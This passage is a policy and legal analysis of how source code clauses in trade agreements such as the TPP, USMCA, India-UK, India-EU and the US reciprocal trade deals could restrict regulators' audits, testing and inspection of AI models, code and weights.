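Environmental groups were the first to use the balance rule successfully. In *Northwest Ecosystem Alliance v. Office of the U.S. Trade Representative*, they objected that two committees advising on wood and paper products had no environmental members. A federal judge in Seattle agreed in November 1999 and ordered the government to appoint at least one to each committee. The judge did not require equal numbers, so industry members kept their large majorities, but an environmental member would now hear what they asked for.

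Public health groups made the same argument and lost. The Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health and its allies wanted public health members on committees whose advice affected matters such as medicines. In 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to decide whether the committees were balanced. It reasoned that Congress had told officials to balance the committees but had given courts no standard for judging which viewpoints a trade committee needed.

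The 2008 ruling left the duty of balance in the law but made it unenforceable in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. It also left the 1999 decision with little value as a precedent. An AI safety group that wanted a seat on the Digital Economy committee could sue elsewhere and hope that another court would disagree with the ruling. It would probably do better to persuade officials, who can still appoint such a member, or to ask Congress to reserve a seat for AI safety, as it has for consumers on the top committee.

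### The case for the system

Officials say they need outside advisers to identify foreign trade barriers and comment on bargaining positions. The International Trade Administration says the consultations also let the United States present a "united front" in negotiations. The argument for outside advice is convincing, because a trade negotiator covers everything from dairy to satellites and can easily miss a drafting error that a specialist would notice.

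In 2018, for example, the digital economy advisers pointed out a problem that few people outside the industry would have seen. The draft agreement defined an internet service provider partly by whether it left content unmodified. American copyright law applied that test only to services that pass data along briefly, so the draft could have excluded companies that the law protected. The advisers proposed moving or rewriting the phrase.

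The need for expertise does not explain why nearly all the experts represent companies, since AI safety evaluators also have technical knowledge. The 2018 manual gave priority to a member's ability to represent the sponsoring organisation's interests and called knowledge of the industry "a secondary consideration".

Defenders can also point to the labour and environment committees, which give other interests a formal place. Siegel (2026), in *Climate voices join federal trade advisory panel*, reported that the Trade Representative's office appointed new members to the environment committee in May 2026, including supporters of a fee on polluting imports. The top committee can record disagreement too. The Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations (2018) sent the government points of consensus on the North American deal, along with majority and additional views.

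The trade advisory system has a separate committee for seasonal and perishable farm products but none for consumers or AI safety. The labour committee may well take an interest in a digital chapter, but officials don't choose its members for their knowledge of model evaluations. Section 135 requires the President to let any private group submit its views informally, but a group without a seat has to do so without seeing the draft.

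The European Union has a comparable problem in a body with more direct power. JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts technical standards for the AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while only 9 per cent came from civil society.

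American trade advisers comment on a text that officials write, whereas members of the European committee JTC 21 help write the standard itself, so a seat on JTC 21 may give a company more influence. National standards bodies still vote on the finished drafts, and the European Commission can decline to recognise them.

### The 2018 report on source code

The clearest published link between these advisers and a source code clause is the digital economy committee's report of 25 September 2018. The committee wanted trade agreements to prohibit governments from requiring source code disclosure as a condition of market access, for example in product certification or service licensing. It wanted the same ban for government purchasing.

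The advisers read the draft of the three-country agreement on a secure website. Officials had posted it there on 31 August, about a month before the government published the text. The digital trade chapter contained the rule the advisers wanted, a commitment not to require access to source code or algorithms. The report "applauds" this commitment and calls the part about algorithms "a first-ever provision".

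This praise takes up one sentence in a long report. The advisers did not discuss whether a safety regulator might need the code, or whether the article left enough room for investigations. Nobody had asked them to, since the law required an opinion on whether the agreement was equitable for their sector, and in 2018 few governments were thinking about inspecting powerful AI models.

Both committees also supported milder secrecy rules. The digital economy advisers welcomed a commitment to keep business data confidential when government bodies test and certify products, and hoped other agreements would include it. The intellectual property advisers praised stronger duties for officials to protect trade secrets that regulators collect. Like the TRIPS rule on test data, these duties apply only after an inspector has obtained the information.

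The record is consistent with the advisers having asked for the article and got it, but does not prove it. The committee listed its objectives under ten headings, so some were likely to match the final text whoever had influenced it. The list also does not ask for a general ban on demands for algorithms, which it mentions only in connection with encryption. The published evidence is therefore weakest for this part of the article, which was new in 2018 and may matter a good deal for AI. Someone may have requested it in a closed meeting or a private letter, or negotiators may have thought of it themselves.

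The committee also failed to get several things it wanted. Mexico did not join an agreement that removes tariffs on technology products. The administration pursued a "dollar-for-dollar" approach to government purchasing that the committee opposed. In 2015 the advisers had called for narrower exceptions to a rule protecting encryption secrets, and in 2018 they found that negotiators had widened them. Industry had the same access on all these subjects, so access alone cannot explain why it succeeded on source code. Perhaps no powerful interest objected to the source code article, while central banks and other government bodies had their own reasons to want exceptions on encryption.

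The Office of Rep. Jayapal (2025) argued that the source code article undermines AI regulation and laws that give people a right to repair their own equipment, but by then the article had been in force for five years. It may now be easier to change. According to ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), the United States declined in July 2026 to extend the agreement in its current form, so the agreement remains in force but is subject to review every year. The current advisers will have a chance to comment on the article before any revised text becomes public.

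A current roster would show which AI developers have the chance to advise negotiators, but not whether their advice changed anything. To find that out, a researcher would need dated advice and drafts, like those that reveal the companies' influence on TRIPS. The Trade Representative's notices of significant departures from committee advice would also help by showing what negotiators rejected, but they may be incomplete. In 2002, many committee members told the GAO that when officials departed from their committee's advice, they informed the committee less than half the time.

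## Treaty texts: the spread of rules against demanding source code

The article that American trade advisers applauded in 2018 is what lawyers call a source code clause. It has only two paragraphs, and its drafters took most of the first from a Pacific trade deal published three years earlier. Negotiators have kept copying and altering that wording, and a change of a few words can decide whether an inspector may ask to see a program before it goes on sale, only after something has gone wrong, or not at all.

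### The parts of a source code clause

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among twelve countries, including the United States, Japan and Malaysia. Many later clauses derive from its Article 14.17. Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) reprints the article with commentary by the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal advice to free-software projects.

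The article binds every member country, but it covers only software owned by people or companies from other members. Japan, for example, may demand the code of a Japanese program but not a Canadian one. Source code clauses generally leave a government free to inspect its own developers. They therefore matter mainly to countries other than the United States, which can pass a law to inspect OpenAI or Anthropic.

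Article 14.17 protects the source code of "mass-market software" and of products that contain it. It does not cover software written for a single customer or software used for critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

A government breaks the rule if it demands source code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The ban covers access as well as transfer, so it applies even if an inspector would only read the code in a secure room and keep it confidential.

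Under Article 14.17 of the TPP, companies can still agree by contract to hand over code, patent proceedings carry on as before, and a government may require a company to modify its code to comply with the law. The chapter does not cover government purchasing. Like most trade agreements, the TPP also has general exceptions for measures necessary for aims such as protecting human life or health. But Article 14.17 lacks the investigation exception found in later clauses, which lets an authority obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case.

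The Software Freedom Law Center thought the exclusions left the rule with almost no effect. But it overstated one of them by treating as exempt any disclosure that regulations require. The text exempts only required changes to the code, and a regulator who can order a change but can't see the code has to trust the company to make it.

The Center also traced the article to Japan. A leaked draft from another negotiation, dated February 2015, attributes nearly the same words to the Japanese government and shows only Colombia objecting. Japan had long worried about disclosure of the software inside its consumer electronics. The Center concluded that other governments accepted the article late and without much thought, because they didn't expect anyone to demand source code. It inferred this from a leak and from the article's odd position in a chapter on electronic commerce, but the conclusion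 seems plausible. If it is right, the article did not begin as a plan by American technology firms to avoid oversight, although they later found it useful.

The United States left the TPP in January 2017. The other eleven countries brought most of it into force at the end of 2018, with Article 14.17 unchanged, and Britain has since joined them.

### Algorithms, certification and accountability

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement's ban is wider than the TPP's in three ways. It is not limited to mass-market software, it has no exclusion for critical infrastructure, and its Article 19.16 also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". The chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

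But Article 19.16 also introduced the investigation exception. A regulator or court can require a company to "preserve and make available" its code or algorithm for a specific case, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The 2018 text is therefore better than the TPP for an inspector with a particular suspicion, but probably worse for one who wants to look at every product before sale, depending on how narrowly "specific" is interpreted.

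Article 207 of the 2020 agreement between the EU and Britain omits the phrase about import, distribution, sale or use, so neither side may require the other's companies to disclose source code, whether or not market access depends on it. The article does not mention algorithms. Its exceptions are longer than the American ones and cover courts, competition authorities and regulators enforcing laws on public safety online. It also confirms that the treaty's general exceptions apply to certification procedures. Certification usually happens before a product goes on sale, so this clause, unlike the American one, expressly addresses checks at that stage. The government would still have to show that its demand met the conditions of a general exception.

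India accepted two more versions of the rule within about a year. Its agreement with Britain took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chronicle.lu's *India-UK Trade Pact Takes Effect, Promising Tariff Cuts & Services Boost* (2026). India and the EU published the text of their agreement in February 2026, when it still had to be ratified. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, compares the two and argues that the EU deal is worse for India.

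The difference lies mostly in two footnotes to Article 12.15 of the British agreement. One protects an algorithm embedded in source code but not the same algorithm in another form, such as technical documentation. A regulator could therefore request a written explanation of how a system ranks loan applicants without asking for protected material. The other mentions "algorithmic accountability" in connection with requiring companies to preserve code and produce it for investigations, inspections, enforcement actions and court proceedings.

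Article 9.9 of the India-EU agreement has neither footnote. It adds "export" to the usual list of market activities and covers software inside products such as smart meters and medical devices. Authorities can obtain code for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement or court proceedings if the request serves a legitimate policy objective and they keep the code confidential. Competition authorities can also obtain it to remedy a violation or lower barriers to entry in digital markets.

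Kushe objects that both exceptions appear to apply only once a case is under way, whereas bias and safety failures are best caught before a system reaches millions of people. The objection is serious, but it applies almost equally to the British agreement, whose accountability footnote also provides for access after an incident. She also fears that companies will claim protection for their algorithms in any form, because Article 9.9 does not distinguish code from other ways of expressing them. This seems less likely, because American negotiators had to add algorithms to their clause by name, so a clause that protects only source code is more naturally read as excluding them.

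Such articles normally bind both sides, so the EU could demand the source code of Indian software only under the same exceptions. In practice, India has more to lose, because European companies are significant suppliers of products that contain AI.

### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

The newest deals have the widest wording. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026, last updated on 18 August), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), quotes the relevant article from ten of the US Agreements on Reciprocal Trade (ARTs), those with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA represents large technology companies and hopes the deals will become a template for later American negotiations.

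Each partner promises not to make American companies or citizens hand over or give access to a technology, a production process or "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The United States makes no such promise in return. Taiwan's agreement comes closest, because both sides affirm that American authorities have no such measures against Taiwanese companies, but this only describes the current situation and would not stop Congress from introducing them.

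The phrase "other proprietary knowledge" comes from investment treaties rather than earlier source code clauses. These treaties have used it since at least the North American agreement of 1992 to stop governments from making foreign investors hand their technology to local companies. The ARTs add "source code" to the list and "provide access to" to the ban. Together, these additions allow a rule against forced technology transfer to cover inspections too. CCIA describes the provisions as keeping companies' core assets from being "exposed to regulators or competitors".

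The extra words matter most when a government demands model weights. Under the older clauses, the government could argue that weights are not source code, so the ban does not cover them. Under an ART, the developer could reply that weights, training records and internal test results are all proprietary knowledge.

The exception for investigations did not expand along with the ban. All ten ARTs have one, worded almost as in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, but it mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the exception would let an authority investigating a particular accident obtain the code but not the weights, which would usually be more informative. The government's best answer is that a demand made during an investigation isn't a condition for doing business, so the ban never applied and no exception is needed. Legal analysis is needed to determine how well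 that answer works for particular AI laws.

The ten texts also differ in smaller ways. Only five exclude government purchasing in the passages CCIA quotes (Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia), although CCIA states that most do. The other five leave more doubt about whether a ministry may insist on seeing the code of a system it wants to buy from an American company. Bangladesh's ban covers only companies that have to disclose "involuntarily", and it expressly exempts commercial contracts.

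Malaysia negotiated the widest exceptions. Besides investigations, government purchasing and commercial contracts, its agreement allows three things:

- The government may require access to software used for critical infrastructure, as far as it needs this to keep the infrastructure working.
- It may require changes to code so that software complies with the law.
- It may take measures for prudential reasons, which normally means protecting depositors or the stability of the financial system.

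Malaysia was one of the original TPP countries, and several of these exceptions closely follow Article 14.17. The infrastructure exception does not depend on a specific investigation, so a regulator could use it for routine checks of an AI system that helps run the electricity grid, but not of a consumer chatbot. Malaysia's text also suggests that the narrower version was an opening offer that other partners accepted, rather than a limit on what Washington would sign.

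| Clause | Who is bound | What is protected | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, Article 14.17 | All members | Source code of mass-market software | Critical infrastructure, contracts, required changes to code, patent cases, government purchasing |
| US-Mexico-Canada, Article 19.16 | All three countries | Source code of any software, and algorithms expressed in it | Specific investigations and court cases, government purchasing |
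| EU-UK, Article 207 | Both sides | Source code of any software | Courts, competition authorities, online safety regulators, contracts, general exceptions for certification |
| India-UK, Article 12.15 | Both sides | Source code and algorithms embedded in it, but not in other forms | Investigations and court cases, with a reference to algorithmic accountability |
| India-EU, Article 9.9 | Both sides | Source code, including in products | Investigations and court cases, competition remedies |
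| Nine ARTs | The partner only | Technology, production processes, source code, other proprietary knowledge | Specific investigations and court cases; government purchasing in four |
| Malaysia's ART | Malaysia only | The same | Investigations, government purchasing, contracts, critical infrastructure, required changes to code, prudential measures |

### Accepting American tests

A second commitment in the ARTs could limit oversight without mentioning source code. Eight of the ten partners agree to admit American goods that meet certain American or international standards or testing procedures, without adding their own conformity assessment (testing, inspecting or certifying a product to check that it meets the rules). Most of these partners must also make it easier to use American procedures for goods that need no independent check in the United States. If American rules let a manufacturer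 vouch for its own product, the partner is under pressure to accept that assurance too.

The duties vary by country. Bangladesh must accept certificates only from governmental or internationally accredited laboratories. Ecuador's duty covers American standards that align with international ones. Indonesia must let accredited American bodies test and certify information and communications equipment. El Salvador and Guatemala have weaker duties, mainly to remove duplicative or unnecessary testing and not to use technical rules as disguised trade barriers.

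These duties apply to goods, including a medical scanner, car or household robot that contains a model. A safety test for a chatbot is probably not covered, because a model that people use over the internet is more naturally a service. CCIA considers the commitments "particularly relevant" to AI-enabled technologies, because separate national tests can delay or block their sale. Duplicate tests of a plug or a battery waste money, but applying the same argument to AI means assuming that a test in one country covers what regulators in another would want to know.

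### Enforcement and exit

Unlike an ordinary trade agreement, the ARTs provide no panel to rule on disputes. A party that believes the other has not complied may review the agreement's terms and act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". If an Indonesian inspector demanded a model's weights and cited the investigation exception, American officials would decide for themselves whether the exception applied and could raise tariffs if they thought it did not.

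Most of the texts give both sides this right, but the partners depend heavily on exports to the United States. Bangladesh's agreement is explicitly one-sided. If consultations fail, the United States may return some or all Bangladeshi goods to the tariff rate that President Trump announced for the country in April 2025. Every ART except Cambodia's also preserves the right to impose extra tariffs for unfair trade practices, import surges or national security, so a partner can face new tariffs even if it keeps all its promises.

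Penalties under older agreements take longer to impose, and the terms take longer to change. The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement now faces annual reviews because the United States declined to extend it. It will expire in 2036 unless all three governments agree to prolong it, and any of them can leave sooner on six months' notice. At each review, Canada and Mexico can ask for a wider exception for AI safety, and the United States can ask for the ART wording. The United States has more bargaining power because its neighbours depend heavily on its market.

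The India-EU agreement provides for a review after five years, which Kushe sees as India's chance to win rights to audit algorithms. But a review only obliges the parties to talk, and the EU could ask for something in return. AI can also change a lot in five years, and any regulator that needs more access before the review will have to work within the exceptions.

### The tariff ruling of February 2026

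Much of the original bargain behind the ARTs disappeared within months of the first signatures. On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose broad tariffs. President Trump had used that law to impose the "reciprocal" tariffs of 2025, and partners had accepted source code rules and many other terms to get those tariffs reduced.

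The ruling concerned the president's powers under American law and did not cancel the ARTs or any article in them. In practice, it removed both the high tariffs that partners had made concessions to escape and the legal basis for quickly restoring them. Bangladesh's agreement, for instance, still refers to the April 2025 rate, but the president can no longer use the emergency law to impose it.

The administration turned to other laws, first imposing a global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows one for 150 days. In March it opened two sets of investigations under Section 301 of the same act, one into alleged excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies and the other into 60 economies' rules on goods made with forced labour. *The Latest on Southeast Asia*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the first set included Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia, all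 of which had already concluded trade deals with the United States.

The temporary tariff, then 10 per cent, expired on 24 July. Section 301 tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on the 60 economies replaced it the same day, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). By late November, fourteen economies also faced proposed tariffs over excess capacity, with headline rates of 15 to 35 per cent.

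The threat behind the source code rules has therefore survived, though it now takes longer to carry out. Section 301 requires an investigation first, which gives a partner time to argue, but it can be used without a treaty. American officials could treat a demand for an AI developer's secrets as an unfair practice even in a country that never ratified an ART, much as they penalised Brazil for its patent law before TRIPS existed.

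### Which agreements are in force

The clauses in the surviving Pacific agreement, the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, the EU-UK agreement and the India-UK agreement are all in force. The status of the ARTs is less clear. CCIA calls them binding commitments, which describes the kind of agreement they are, not whether they have taken effect. Each one requires both sides to complete their domestic procedures and notify each other in writing. The agreements with Cambodia and Taiwan then take effect almost at once, and the others within 90 days.

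There appears to be no public list of the ARTs in force, so the ten signed or published texts cannot all be assumed to be in force. The record is fullest for Guatemala and Malaysia, and it shows delay in both cases.

Guatemala's agreement was due to take effect once the temporary US tariff lapsed in late July, according to *Guatemala's US Trade Deal Hangs on a July Tariff Deadline* (Lopez, 2026). On the day the tariff lapsed, *Luego de decisión sobre aranceles, Guatemala debe acelerar aplicación del Acuerdo* (Smith, 2026) reported that the agreement still lacked an approval. A month later, business representatives quoted in Prensa Libre's *Guatemala enfrenta retos para cumplir compromisos del ART con Estados Unidos* (2026) feared that Guatemala might break its commitments as an election campaign and a change of government approached.

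That worry shows how a treaty can lock in rules even before anyone is sure it is binding. Exporters who would pay the tariffs have good reason to press their government to comply with every article, including articles on software that they have never read. An AI inspectorate would have to argue against these exporters as well as the US government.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States on 26 October 2025. According to Stock's *Malaysia and the United States*, Malaysia made wide commitments in return for a 19 per cent tariff on most goods and no tariff on 1,711 categories that made up about 12 per cent of its exports to the United States. On 15 March 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" because of the US Supreme Court's ruling. The government retreated from his statement the next day, then confirmed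 it on 17 March.

Stock concluded that Malaysia had formally left the agreement, but later events do not support that. In June the government still described the agreement as unratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that in July the minister promised to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, a step that would make little sense if Malaysia had already left.

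By November Johari was relying on the ART. American officials had indicated a tariff of 18 to 25 per cent for Malaysia over excess capacity, and he answered that the total could not exceed the agreement's 19 per cent. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026) reports that the talks will run into the first quarter of 2027. In Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026), Johari argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of being among the first to sign.

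Malaysia has not ratified the agreement, so the source code clause does not yet bind its regulators. But the government will find it awkward to ignore its own commitments if it wants Washington to honour the tariff terms. A Malaysian official who proposed AI inspections this winter would probably be told that the timing was bad.

### The WTO agreement that left source code out

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, the largest digital trade agreement so far, has no source code clause. On 28 March 2026, in Yaoundé, 66 WTO members agreed to bring it into force among themselves. *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) with the Japanese and Singaporean governments, puts their share of world trade at about 70 per cent. The 66 do not include India or the United States, which had withdrawn its support for a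 source code rule in these talks in 2023.

The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) includes the agreement's full text as an attachment. The agreement covers electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, and requires legal protection for consumers and personal data. It also has weaker provisions on cybersecurity and open government data, and it adapts the WTO's general and security exceptions. Nothing in the agreement stops a safety authority from asking a developer for code.

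The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 others would be enough. Participants had asked the WTO's General Council to make the agreement part of WTO law, but the Council decides by consensus and could not reach one. The participants therefore attached interim arrangements, including their own version of the WTO's dispute procedure, with arbitration in place of appeals.

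A source code clause could still come back. The parties must review the agreement within two years of its entry into force, and further negotiations may cover issues left unresolved in the earlier talks or "such other issues as the Parties may introduce". But an amendment needs consensus in the agreement's committee, so a single government could block it. Even if adopted, a substantive amendment would bind only the parties that accepted it. Any party can also leave the agreement on 60 days' notice, which makes it a poor way to lock in source code secrecy.

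China is among the 66. In DFAT's release, its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, supports putting the agreement into effect promptly and hopes the WTO will play a greater role in digital trade rules. He does not mention source code, and China's record on it is mixed. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement that leaves source code for future discussion. Its 2020 trade deal with the United States bans forcing American companies to transfer technology to Chinese ones but has no separate clause on source code. But in 2021 China applied to join the surviving Pacific agreement, where it would have to accept Article 14.17 or negotiate an exception.

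Jose and Kaukab (2025) observe in *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* that much of the rule-making on digital trade now takes place in bilateral and regional deals, and give the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions as an example. The United States wants the WTO to make that ban permanent, but some developing countries object. Meanwhile, it has written support for the ban into deals with one partner after another. US source code rules have spread in the same way, but unlike the ban on duties, they are not in the WTO agreement.

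## Legal analysis: which oversight demands the rules would block

Whether a source code clause gets in a regulator's way depends mostly on what the regulator asks for, and when. Suppose a country passes a law for developers of the most powerful AI models, foreign ones included. Each developer must do five things:

- Publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It may leave out trade secrets.
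- File its test results with a safety authority.
- Let the authority's testers send prompts to each new model through an interface before release.
- Open its model weights and source code to an audit every year, starting before release.
- Hand over any source code that the authority requests after a serious incident.

The authority must keep what it learns confidential. A developer that refuses any of these demands may not sell its model in the country.

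The table tests the demands against Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, Article 12.15 of the India-UK agreement, and the ART wording in the *Cambodia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which has only the standard exception for specific investigations. "Allowed" means the clause does not reach the demand, or an exception covers it. "Arguable" means both sides have a serious reading of the clause. "Barred" means the country would have to rely on a general or security exception, if the agreement has one. No trade tribunal is known to have ruled on a source code clause, so every entry is a prediction.

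| Demand | US-Mexico-Canada | India-UK | Typical ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Allowed: it contains no code | Allowed: it contains no code | Allowed: the developer may leave out its secrets |
| File test results | Allowed: results are not code | Allowed: results are not code | Arguable: unpublished results may be "proprietary knowledge" |
| Testing through an interface before release | Allowed, on the better reading: testers see answers, not code | Allowed, for the same reason | Arguable: an unreleased model may be a "technology" that the developer has to "provide access to" |
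| Yearly audit of code | Probably barred: it is a condition of sale, and a standing audit is hard to call "specific" | Allowed for regulators and designated bodies: the exception covers inspections and lacks the word "specific" | Probably barred, for the same reasons as under the US-Mexico-Canada clause |
| Yearly audit of weights | Arguable: weights are probably not code, but may be part of an "algorithm" | Allowed for the same bodies: even if weights count as code, the exception covers inspections | Barred: weights are very likely "technology" or "proprietary knowledge", and the exception covers only code and algorithms |
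| Code after an incident | Allowed: this is a specific investigation | Allowed: the exception covers investigations | Allowed: this is a specific investigation |

### Are model weights source code?

None of the three agreements defines source code, so a panel would interpret the term under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the agreement's purpose.

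The ordinary meaning of "source code" favours the regulator, because nobody writes model weights and nobody can read billions of numbers the way they can read a program. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that draft enforcement rules for the AI Act list source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure as separate things the European Commission could inspect. An EU draft does not bind a trade panel, but it is some evidence of how people in the field use the terms.

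A developer's home government would rely on the treaty's purpose instead. The clause exists to stop governments from extracting valuable technology, and a rival would usually gain more from a model's weights than from the code that runs them. The government could also cite the computer scientists who told Jones and colleagues that computer science has no settled definition of source code. People often use "code" for machine-learning models too, so the brief concludes that a panel might reasonably extend the term to algorithms, datasets and even training data. That seems too pessimistic, because a treaty's purpose can help a panel choose between meanings a word already has, but few programmers would call a dataset source code.

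The developer has a better argument that the weights are part of an "algorithm", which the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement defines as a sequence of steps. When a model answers a prompt, the computer multiplies the input by one set of weights after another, and without the weights these steps would produce nonsense. But Article 19.16 protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code". The code expresses the model's architecture and training procedure, while the weights normally sit in a separate file that the code loads. On a literal reading, the clause therefore covers the instructions for building and running the model but not the weights.

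The argument that model weights express an algorithm would not protect them under the India-UK agreement, where a footnote excludes the expression of an algorithm in any form other than source code. If a panel accepted the argument, the footnote would exclude the weights because they are not source code.

Under an ART, the regulator has few good arguments. It could argue that "proprietary knowledge" means something a person can learn and reuse, and that nobody learns much from reading a list of numbers. But the clause also covers "a particular technology", and a trained model surely is one. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, says in an FAQ that the clause means Malaysia can't compel American companies to "surrender" technology to operate there. "Surrender" suggests a permanent handover, which would leave room for supervised inspection. But the ban also covers providing access, so the ministry's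 paraphrase is narrower than what Malaysia signed.

### Can a clause block testing that never touches the code?

Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the rule against requiring access to source code can block even black-box testing. In *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022), she points out that application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another, are themselves written in source code, so a law that requires access to an API would require access to source code. *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021), her earlier study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, concluded that compulsory audits of a system's inputs and outputs would violate the rule. If she is right, governments could require black-box testing only where an exception applied.

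The argument does not show that using software written in code amounts to having access to that code. Someone who uses a bank's website sends requests to its software without seeing the source code, and so does a tester who sends prompts to a model. Irion has a stronger point about laws that make companies publish the details of an interface or build a standard one for auditors, since companies might then have to reveal some of their code, but the hypothetical authority needs only an account.

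The ART wording is riskier for the authority because it protects "technology" as well as code. The authority can argue that the developer is giving testers only the access every customer will have on release day. This argument is weaker if the testers want a version without safeguards, which no customer will get.

### Is a standing audit a "specific" inspection?

The exception in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement and the ARTs lets an authority obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A regulator defending yearly audits would point to the words "inspection" and "examination". Bank examiners and factory inspectors make routine visits without suspecting anyone, and if the drafters had wanted to require suspicion, they could have listed only "investigation". Each audit would also concern a named company and model on a particular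 date, which seems enough to make it "specific".

The developer's side would argue that the word "specific" has to exclude something. If a law opened every developer's code to inspection every year and a panel counted each inspection as specific, the exception would defeat the ban. Irion, and Jones and colleagues, both describe the American exceptions as allowing access only case by case, with no room for general checks before release. Critics of the clauses have an incentive to read the exceptions narrowly, because that makes the clauses look worse, but their articles may later be quoted against a regulator who relies on the exception. Even so, the narrow reading is probably correct for a blanket duty on all developers.

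A regulator could improve its chances by issuing a separate order for each audit, naming the model and the question to settle, such as whether the filter against requests for help with biological weapons works as the company describes. This would slow audits, since a developer can contest each order. Separate orders would not protect the "always-on" oversight through a live interface that Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended for algorithmic systems with a high potential for harm. If such a connection gave access to code, it could not plausibly count as a specific inspection.

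The India-UK exception drops the word "specific" and adds designated conformity assessment bodies, which normally certify products before sale. An inspection therefore does not need an incident to trigger it, which makes the exception wider than its footnote on algorithmic accountability might suggest. Jones and colleagues interpret nearly identical wording in Britain's agreement with Ukraine as allowing checks before and after release. They also complain that "designated conformity assessment body" has no definition. A private audit firm or a nonprofit evaluator such as METR might not qualify unless the government formally appointed it.

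Kushe's objection that the India-EU exceptions come too late to prevent harm therefore fits that agreement better than the India-UK one.

### Is a licensing duty a condition of doing business?

The US-Mexico-Canada clause forbids demands for code only when access is a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software, and the ARTs forbid them only when access is a condition of doing business in the country. The hypothetical law easily fits both descriptions, because a developer that refuses an audit loses its right to sell.

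The country might try to avoid the prohibition by only fining developers that refuse access. A developer could then keep selling while it refused, so access would not literally be a condition of sale. The developer's government would answer that a duty every seller must meet is a condition, whatever the penalty. A panel would probably consider how large the fine was and whether repeated refusals could lead to a sales ban.

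The penalty matters most after an incident in an ART country, if the authority wants weights as well as code. The exception doesn't cover weights, so the authority would have to argue that a demand made during an investigation isn't a condition of doing business. That argument is persuasive if the authority can only impose a fine, but much less persuasive if it can suspend sales until the developer complies, which is a power a safety authority will want after a serious accident. The exception also weakens the argument, because negotiators had little reason to write an exception for investigations if the ban never applied to them.

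The India-UK article does not mention conditions, so changing the penalty would not help there. The two governments have described the article differently. India's junior commerce minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of parliament that neither country would require source code "as a condition for conducting business", according to Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*. The British government's page for the chapter, *UK-India CETA chapter 12 digital trade*, summarises the rule as meaning that software owners cannot be made to transfer or disclose source code, with no mention of conditions. The British version is closer to the text, which is where a panel would start.

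### The general and security exceptions

A country that breaches a source code clause can still defend itself under the agreement's general exceptions. Most trade agreements take these from Article XIV of the WTO's services treaty, which sets three tests. The measure must serve a listed aim, such as public order or the protection of human life and health. It must be necessary for that aim, so a panel will compare it with alternatives that restrict trade less. And the government must not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises protectionism.

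Irion emphasises that the burden of proof is on the country that made the rule. That burden is heavier for AI because governments have not agreed on how to audit a model. The necessity test would probably be the hardest part for that country. The developer's government could propose black-box testing or document checks as milder alternatives. It could also argue that a compulsory law is unnecessary because Anthropic and OpenAI already choose to give outside evaluators access by contract. The regulator's best reply is that a contract doesn't achieve the same level of protection because the company can end it.

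A measure with a good purpose can also fail the test for discrimination. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American bans on online betting were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still failed to justify them, because a separate law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that audited foreign AI developers but exempted its own start-ups could lose for the same reason.

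Jones and colleagues quote another group of legal scholars, Mitchell, Let and Tang, who advise AI regulators to demand source code only in exceptional, high-risk cases if they want to rely on the general exceptions. Frontier safety rules can follow that advice more easily than most software regulation can, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is an obvious threat to human life, and a law that covers only the most powerful models is already narrow. An audit law for every hiring tool or shopping app would be much harder to defend. Irion likewise thinks risk-based rules fit the exceptions better than broad ones.

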